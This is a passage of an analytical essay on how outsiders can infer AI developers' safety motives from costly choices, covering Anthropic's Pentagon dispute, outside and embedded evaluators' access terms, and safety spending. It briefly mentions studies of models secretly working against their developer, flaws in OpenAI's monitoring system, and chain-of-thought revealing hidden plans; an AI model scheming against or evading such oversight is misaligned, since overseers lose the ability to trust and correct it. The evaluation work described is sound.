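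On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

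The outcome will affect which contract terms other developers are willing to refuse. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if the department can respond to any safeguard it dislikes with a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If the ruling stands, some careful developers will presumably accept terms they would once have rejected. Accepting such terms would then be weaker evidence that a developer is careless.

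### The terms rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reportedly agreed earlier that month to let the military use its Grok model for any lawful purpose.

OpenAI said in a July statement of principles that its defence contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This list of stated limits is at least as long as Anthropic's.

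The department may have accepted terms from OpenAI that it would not accept from Anthropic, which would support Lin's view that it was punishing a critic. Or OpenAI's contracts may let the department decide what counts as directing a weapon. OpenAI said in its statement that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Without the full contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI got the same protections by negotiating better or accepted weaker ones. Either way, OpenAI has not lost the contract over its limits, so they are weaker evidence of its motives than Anthropic's refusal is of Anthropic's.

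Accepting the work hurt OpenAI's standing with some of its own staff. According to Fortune (2026), nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse the same two uses, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy. Anthropic competes with both companies for researchers, so easier recruitment may have offset part of the revenue it lost.

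### What Anthropic could foresee

As with the delay of Claude in 2022, only the losses Anthropic expected are evidence of its motives. Some of the sums people later quoted were much easier to foresee than others.

| Loss | Size | What Anthropic could foresee on 26 February |
|---|---|---|
| The July 2025 agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | Almost certain |
| All contracts with government agencies | Under 1% of annual revenue, according to Anthropic's prospectus | A serious risk, since Hegseth had threatened it |
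| Sales to defence contractors and similar clients | 50 to 100% of that revenue, according to its executives | A serious risk, though the scope was unclear |
| All lost business in 2026 | "Multiple billions of dollars", according to its executives | Possible, if the broadest threat survived in court |
| Damage to its reputation | Unknown | Foreseeable, but almost impossible to price |

The contract itself was a small sacrifice. It was worth at most $100 million a year, or $50 million in six months, which is about 0.3% of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. The department might not have spent the full amount.

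The figure of billions comes from statements that Anthropic's executives filed with its lawsuits, as Reuters' Babu and Thomas reported on 9 March. Four days earlier, Amodei (2026) had written in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Amodei was reassuring customers, while the executives were trying to persuade a judge that the company needed urgent help. But both accounts can be true, because Amodei was describing the department's letter, which applied to work on department contracts, and the executives were describing what would happen if the wider bans also stood.

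Anthropic knew about the threats when it refused. Amodei (2026) listed them in the refusal itself, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He also gave two reasons to doubt them. The government had never applied the label to an American company, and it made little sense to call Claude both a security risk and essential to national security. If Anthropic thought it had a 10% chance of losing $2 billion, its expected loss was $200 million, as much as the entire contract. At 40%, it was $800 million.

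When Anthropic kept the two bans in autumn 2025, it was mainly risking a contract it could easily do without, but when it kept them after 24 February, it was risking a large part of its business. Suppose 80% of careful developers and 50% of careless ones would have kept the bans at the lower risk, and 60% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones at the higher risk. An outsider who initially thought Anthropic was 50% likely to be careful should then raise that probability to about 62% on the first decision alone, but to 75% once Anthropic kept the bans at the higher risk.

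Even the second decision has a less flattering explanation. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the dispute was already in the newspapers, so backing down would have embarrassed him in front of his staff and customers. Fearon calls this an audience cost, and it could have made even a careless company keep its commitment. Still, Anthropic had chosen to speak publicly about the issue, which a company that expected to give way would have had reason to avoid.

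Some of what followed the February refusal was hard to predict. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the prospectus lists the restrictions alongside the Pentagon dispute as government actions that could hurt the business. Listing them together does not show that the restrictions were a punishment for the refusal, so outsiders shouldn't count them as part of its cost.

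### What followed

Lin's injunction blocked the broadest measures within a month. By April, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, Anthropic could not hold defence contracts but could still serve other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that federal contractors relying on Anthropic's models still face legal risk and disruption.

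The court record contains some evidence of lost business. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the ban. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic has since claimed its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business, and notes that this is the company's own estimate.

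Outsiders can't check that estimate, because nobody can observe the sales Anthropic would otherwise have made. But the ban clearly did not cripple the company, which earned slightly more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half of the year. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company still warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra contractual protection.

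The government also kept using some of Anthropic's products. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, says that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Anthropic has opened Mythos 5.2 to approved cybersecurity teams in the American public sector through Amazon's government cloud. Security agencies evidently find the model hard to do without, which limits what the government can take away from Anthropic.

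The refusal also brought in users. Over the weekend after Trump's order, Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's American App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. But the chart measures downloads rather than income, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that pay by usage. Its later growth doesn't show that the refusal raised income either, because new models and rising demand for AI would have increased its revenue anyway. Anthropic may have expected some goodwill, since it had long used safety as a selling point, but it is very unlikely to have counted on enough to cover a loss of billions.

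### The bar on Chinese-owned customers

Five months before the Pentagon dispute peaked, Anthropic gave up revenue with much less publicity. It refused to serve customers in China, but their subsidiaries elsewhere could buy Claude until September 2025, when Anthropic barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other countries it did not serve. The Financial Times reported an Anthropic executive's estimate that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

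That was a large sum for Anthropic, whose revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion. If the ban cost $200 million a year, Anthropic gave up about 9% of its annualized revenue, compared with about 0.3% for the Pentagon contract the following year. This comparison somewhat overstates the sacrifice, because Anthropic was growing so fast that $200 million was soon a much smaller share of its revenue. It is also unclear whether the executive meant an annual figure. But Anthropic chose the ban and its timing, and could look up what many of the affected customers were paying, so it could foresee most of the loss.

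Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. It said that Chinese law could force these companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to help develop their own models. The second concern is also commercial, because some of those models would compete with Claude. A developer that cared little about safety might well have accepted the same loss to avoid being copied. OpenAI had its own reasons to be wary of Chinese users, and blocked access to its developer services from mainland China in July 2024.

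Barring Chinese-owned companies was also politically useful. Amodei had campaigned for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and his case would have looked weak if Anthropic had been selling its best models to those companies at the same time. If he also hoped to win favour in Washington, it did not work for long. By March, the government had given Anthropic a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

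The ban shows that Anthropic will give up a meaningful share of its revenue for an aim it cares about, but it is much weaker evidence that the aim was safety.

### Restrictions that developers relaxed

Google was the first large AI company to publicly refuse military work. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Later that year it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

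The $10 billion figure overstates what Google gave up, because Google might not have won the contract and admitted that it lacked some of the required certifications. Keeping the Maven contract would also have harmed Google, because its staff were protesting.

In February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. OpenAI had deleted its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and in 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

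The military market for AI was much smaller in 2018 than in 2025, so the bans cost the companies more potential revenue as time went on. The companies may have held these principles only while the cost was low, or the war in Ukraine and China's progress in AI may have changed the minds of people who had sincerely supported the bans. The timing fits both explanations, and the companies could delete the bans without paying anyone a penalty.

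Anthropic also gradually relaxed its rules for the military until only two remained, and it has kept those two through nine months of exclusion from defence contracts. On 20 November, the day after the company's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk because of its terms of service. He complained that the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two bans described in court. If he is right, Anthropic is turning away more military business, at greater cost, than its public account suggests.

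## Access for outside testers

The Pentagon could read Anthropic's contract terms and publicly criticize them, but outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. This pre-deployment access usually costs the developer little money. The main drawback for the developer is the risk that testers will find something embarrassing, which is greater if the developer has something to hide.

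### Time, staff and leaks

Testing takes up time just before a launch, when a developer can least spare it. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology skills, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. Reaching 20 would have taken another 16 business days, or a little over three weeks. Under the assumptions used earlier for Anthropic's training delay, a company of Anthropic's size would defer between $0.2 billion and $1.2 billion in sales by delaying a launch that long.

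A developer can avoid much of that cost by admitting testers earlier. In a survey answer to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as candidates for launch. An early checkpoint may behave differently from the finished model, so testers still need time with the final version. Testing can also happen on a schedule unrelated to launches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models at the time, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

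Staff to support outside testers cost comparatively little. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. If OpenAI assigned three full-time employees to help them, at $1 million a year each, it would spend about $1 million over that period.

AI companies fear that outside evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In the pilot it describes, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks last summer. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building.

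A leak would hurt a careful developer as much as a careless one, so accepting the risk of a leak does little to distinguish them. That risk also gives a careless developer a respectable excuse for restrictions it wants for other reasons.

### Why a bad finding costs a careless developer more

Suppose giving outside testers access costs any developer 1 in time and staff, and a damaging published finding costs another 10. Testers have a 10% chance of finding something damaging at a careful developer and a 60% chance at a careless one, so access costs the careful developer 2 on average and the careless one 7. If being believed is worth 4 to each, only the careful developer admits testers. If both could earn the same trust by donating 2 to safety research, both would donate, and the donation would not show which one is careful.

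A careful developer also benefits when testers find flaws, because it wants to fix its models before they hurt anyone. After the summer pilot found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, the company told METR and Redwood that it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, though neither had verified the fixes. A careless developer benefits only if the flaw would later have embarrassed it or lost it money.

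The difference between 10% and 60% depends on what the testers look for. Whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon depends mostly on how capable the model is, and a careful developer may well get the more alarming result. Testers learn much more about a company's care by checking whether it ran the tests it had promised or ignored a warning from its own staff.

A developer may also be unaware of problems it would want to hide. If it has never looked for them, it could readily give outside testers access and seem careful until the testers published their report.

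In theory, refusing access should also be a sign that a developer's models are less safe. If the developers with the safest models admit testers, outsiders will think worse of the rest. The safest of the rest then have a reason to admit testers as well, and this repeats until only the developers with the least safe models refuse. Economists call this unraveling. It is unlikely to be complete among AI developers, because a careful developer may refuse for fear of leaks, and a careless one can agree to terms that make a damaging report unlikely.

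### How the terms change the cost

Testing time shows how much the terms matter. If four days of testing turned up a fifth as many problems as 20 days, the chance of a damaging finding in the example would fall from 10% to 2% for the careful developer and from 60% to 12% for the careless one. Access would then cost them 1.2 and 2.2. Both would gain from it, and outsiders could no longer tell them apart. (Testers probably find the easiest problems first, so four days may be worth more than a fifth of 20.)

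| Term | Easy for a careless developer to accept | Hard for a careless developer to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | A few days before launch | At least 20 business days, or continuing access |
| Model version | Only the product, with its safeguards on | Also early checkpoints, internal models and a copy without safeguards |
| Internal data and reasoning records | The model's answers only | Its raw reasoning, training data and records of past incidents |
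| Who pays | The developer, which can hire someone else next time | A pooled fund or a government |
| Who may publish | The developer approves the report | The testers, who say where the developer removed something |
| Effect on release | None | The launch waits until somebody outside the company is satisfied |

Real arrangements combine features from both columns. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received a less restricted version of the model and the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. That text can reveal plans that the model's final answer conceals. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, but readers could not tell whether the approval had changed anything.

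Outside testers also need enough time for the amount of material they have to review. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in at first had two days on site, and eventually six. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

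Testers can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that receiving access to unreleased models and free computing power from them gives it an incentive to stay on good terms. A developer that dislikes a report can also invite a different tester next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

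Developers usually want time to fix a problem before testers publish it. OpenAI included such a delay in the principles for outside assessors that it issued in September, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. It also lets the developer announce the problem and the fix together, which makes the finding less damaging to the developer.

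Developers would give up the most by letting outside testers stop a release, and they have shown little sign of doing so. They have held models back after tests, but they made those decisions themselves.

### From six months to a few days

OpenAI gave testers about six months with GPT-4 before launching it in March 2023. By April 2025, some testers of its latest models had only days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester called this reckless, and some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI said that it still put safety first, and that it used automated tools and tested nearly final versions of its models.

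The best-known case came between those dates, in May 2024, when OpenAI squeezed its new tests for catastrophic risks into one week to launch GPT-4o on the date its leaders had chosen. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which relays a Washington Post report, says that OpenAI invited staff to the launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source said.

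OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed member of the team responsible for the tests said the team had completed all of them on a compressed timetable. The same person conceded that this was not the best way to do it and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

These figures don't all measure the same thing, because the week for GPT-4o refers largely to OpenAI's own testing, while the Financial Times compared the time given to evaluators. Some shortening is reasonable, since automated tests can run thousands of questions in hours, and a small improvement on a well-tested model may need less scrutiny than GPT-4 did.

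But automation helps least with thinking of tests that the developer didn't, which is the main thing outsiders contribute. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work on Astra to fit the time available, even though it was testing the model after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had good reason to look thorough. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another organisation that tests AI models, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and he expects this to get worse.

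Shorter testing is only weak evidence that OpenAI became less careful, because competition makes each week of delay before a launch more expensive for all developers. It is better evidence that brief access before a launch now costs so little that careless developers can offer it as readily as careful ones.

### The September pledges

Embedded evaluators could remove the deadline. They work inside a company for longer, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called on every frontier company to give such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and assess its models' alignment. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Altman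 promised the same for OpenAI.

Giving outside testers months of access to a company is a much more demanding promise than giving them a few days with a finished model. A company can prepare for a short visit, but it would struggle to hide a neglected safety rule for months from someone who can read its documents and talk informally with its engineers.

Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's", including the chance to watch models in training, follow decisions about their release and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

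For Anthropic, $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The money is expected but has not been deposited, and Accenture may use some of the new capacity to evaluate other developers. The sum is therefore much weaker evidence of Anthropic's care than what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish, which Anthropic said it was still working out.

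Accenture's independence is also open to question because it has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the use of Anthropic's products in large companies. When NPR asked about this, Accenture pointed to press releases that did not address the conflict, and Anthropic did not respond. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard if its work promoting Anthropic's products counts as significant.

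According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now but thinks pooled or government money should replace its own. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. One advantage Accenture has over a small non-profit is that it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's goodwill.

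Anthropic said in September that it would name more evaluators "in the coming weeks", as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports. By late November it did not appear to have done so, or to have published detailed terms for Accenture's access. METR examined some of Anthropic's internal data that autumn and published an uncomfortable estimate of how fast Anthropic's development was speeding up. That access carried a real risk of bad news, but it was much more limited than the access of an evaluator who works in the building all year.

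### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI has published more detail, and the detail has brought it more criticism. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
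| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, are the best documented. The six researchers will write two reports, one on whether training rewards models for undermining their developers and one on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect what readers can judge for themselves.

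The rules are stricter for what OpenAI employees tell Apollo, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

OpenAI can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

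Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes similar conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

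In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Under the new terms, OpenAI can still withhold information, but the right to report a refusal is valuable because readers may learn that something was withheld. A developer with a lot to hide would be reluctant to have a long list of refusals published.

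Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It specialises in interpretability, and its work is meant mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct faults, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation,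 which an employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to want.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Having lost their jobs, they may judge OpenAI harshly, but they also know what the evaluators had been asking for. The dismissals, justified or not, may make other employees more guarded with outside evaluators.

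OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for some of the limits. Its Slack contains messages about medical appointments and salary disputes as well as safety debates, and an outsider who publishes reports and may later work for a rival is a greater risk than an employee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* therefore includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Even a careful developer would probably have been unwilling to give four outside organisations everything its own staff can see. But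 Altman had promised something close to that two months earlier, presumably knowing that Slack contained private material.

The scope is a more serious shortcoming than the missing Slack messages. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They mainly cover models and the tools for testing and monitoring them. Even a careful company can produce a badly behaved model, so finding one would be weaker evidence of carelessness than finding that OpenAI ignores its own rules, which it has not yet agreed to let anyone check. Still, nobody forced OpenAI to choose assessors this credible. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements are worth having, and I think most readers of their terms should agree.

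However, OpenAI was under pressure because California had just sued it over the Hugging Face attack and 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control. A careless company would also have wanted respected outsiders in its offices then, particularly if it could choose whom they met. The pilots will become better evidence if OpenAI widens them in 2027, when Transluce expects to return with broader access, and if it does so after an unflattering report.

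### When access becomes a duty

The four agreements also help OpenAI keep another, easier promise. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. That phrase doesn't specify how long the evaluator stays, what it sees or whether it may publish. A company could meet this part of the pledge while choosing the easier option in every row of the table of terms.

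The Accord is voluntary, and NPR took it as a sign that the government planned no regulation for now. Like the White House commitments of 2023, it may therefore be most valuable to the companies that would have had to change the most under regulation.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments "support our commitments" under the Accord, and concludes that political pressure forced the company to act. One sentence is weak evidence for that conclusion, but OpenAI did cite the Accord and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. If outsiders come to judge the company by the Accord, it can keep its word while giving testers much less access than Altman offered.

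Laws on outside testing are still patchy. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but not to use any. According to NPR, the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. The Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself and to fine a company that denies it access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with revenue of $33 billion, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation. Illinois has a rule on audits that goes further than either law and takes effect in 2028.

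Once a law requires every developer to admit auditors, admitting them is no longer evidence of a developer's motives. The auditors' findings can still be informative, and so can access that goes well beyond the legal minimum. The public may be better off even without this signal, because it no longer has to guess about conditions at companies that would have refused audits.

A coming law also makes early access cheaper. If audits cost 3 a year and a developer expects to need them from 2028 anyway, starting in 2027 adds only 3 to its costs. Going first also has an advantage, because lawmakers and standards bodies tend to copy existing arrangements. OpenAI says it is sharing its protocols partly to advance discussion about norms. If approved lists of employees became the norm, every later auditor would have to work with such lists.

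The value of a legally required audit depends largely on what auditors must do. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check how a developer carried out its own tests, from robustness assessments, which use independent methods. If a law required only confirmation, a developer could choose easy tests and pass its audit by running them properly. The Forum's report leaves developers to decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders.

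Kokotajlo wants the law to specify how extensive evaluations must be, because testers who depend on an invitation have to accept the developer's terms. An auditor with a legal right of access could publish a finding the developer disliked and still return the next year, unless the law also let the developer choose its auditor.

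## Safety spending that pays for itself

A developer gives up little by starting audits early if it expects a law to require them, and nothing by adopting a safety measure that makes money. Suppose a measure costs 10 and brings in 12 from extra sales. Even a developer indifferent to safety would adopt it for the profit of 2, so outsiders can't tell from its adoption whether a developer is careful. They should look at the net cost, which is the outlay minus the commercial, legal and reputational gains.

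### Late and uncertain returns

Developers rarely know in advance that they will receive the 12. If the chance is one in two, the expected return is 6 and the net cost is 4. A careful developer that values the resulting safety at 5 would still spend the money, but a careless one would not. Delay can also create a net cost. A company that wants to earn 20% a year on its money values 12 received in three years at about 7 today, which makes the net cost about 3.

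A safety measure that later makes a profit can still be evidence of care, because motives depend on what the developer expected when it adopted the measure.

Developers can also choose how much to spend on many measures. Suppose the first $10 million a developer spends on security brings in $12 million, and the next $10 million brings in only $4 million. A developer that doesn't care about safety would stop after the first $10 million. One that spends the full $20 million gives up $6 million in profit, and that sacrifice is the evidence that it cares about safety. The first $10 million may well prevent more harm than the second, even though it isn't evidence of the developer's motive.

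### Where the money comes back

Training on human feedback is probably the clearest case of a safety technique that also helps sell the product. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described it as a standard technique for making AI both better and safer. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. A developer that cared only about sales would have paid for most of this training. It might have spent less on teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, although that also makes a chatbot easier to sell.

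Protecting a model's weights also protects the developer's most valuable trade secret. Suppose a theft would cost the developer 50 and everyone else another 100, because criminals could use the model. A security measure that costs 2 and lowers the chance of theft by five percentage points saves the developer 2.5, so any developer would buy it. A second measure that also costs 2 but lowers the chance by only two more points saves the developer 1 and everyone else 2, so only a developer that cares about the harm to others would buy it. To judge Anthropic's security work, outsiders would therefore need to know how far it exceeds what the company needs to protect its own property.

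Business customers may pay more for a model they can trust. Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that large companies want models that are easy to control and understand, and that Anthropic's commercial success followed from its aim of building safe AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The claim is plausible given Anthropic's customers. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that most of its revenue came from businesses that built its models into their own products, and those businesses take the blame when a model goes wrong.

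However, it is hard to tell how much of the revenue is due to safety. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, and these businesses may use it simply because it does those jobs well. When growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz mainly blamed the practical quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. No public figures show what buyers would pay for a safer model of equal ability.

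Safety work can also prevent losses. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company may discover a model's unexpected abilities only after release, and may then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense". Suppose a withdrawal would cost a developer 50, and testing makes it ten percentage points less likely. The testing is then worth 5 to the developer, even if it has no interest in safety.

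Enforcing usage policies is another kind of safety work that reduces Anthropic's revenue. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the company estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them. Some of the violations may have nothing to do with safety, and cutting customers off on suspicion would be unfair to the innocent ones. But if faster enforcement had halved that revenue, Anthropic would have given up around $1 billion, about five times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. The company expects the share to fall as enforcement improves. If it does, the lost revenue will be better evidence that Anthropic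 cares about safety than most of the spending it advertises.

Safety spending also helps with recruitment. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI's Superalignment team. If 300 researchers would each accept $500,000 a year less to work for a developer that takes safety seriously, the developer saves $150 million a year. A careless developer could get the same saving only by deceiving people who can see what happens inside the company. Researchers may leave when they discover that a safety team has no chips, as several did at OpenAI, so the saving probably wouldn't last.

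The return from influence over regulation is less certain and can be negative. Lawmakers may listen more to a developer with a reputation for care when they write rules, and Big Technology reports that Amodei hopes Anthropic's size will help him influence the industry's direction. But CNA quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company's positions on regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company's dispute with the Pentagon gave investors reason to take this warning seriously.

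### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described safety less optimistically to investors than Amodei had to Fortune. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that in the draft prospectus Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. The company said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive talent and safety, but gave no figure for safety spending.

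If the returns on safety spending are unclear, some of it may cost the company more than it brings in, which would be some evidence that the company cares about safety. But a company selling shares has good reason to be cautious about promising a profit from anything, so its caution doesn't show that it expects to lose money on safety.

Anthropic disclosed that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July 2026. This is evidence of Anthropic's motives only to the extent that it exceeds the share a purely commercial developer would have used. If that developer would have used 4%, only the remaining 2 percentage points count as evidence. The sample week may be unrepresentative, and the figure depends on which research Anthropic counts as safety.

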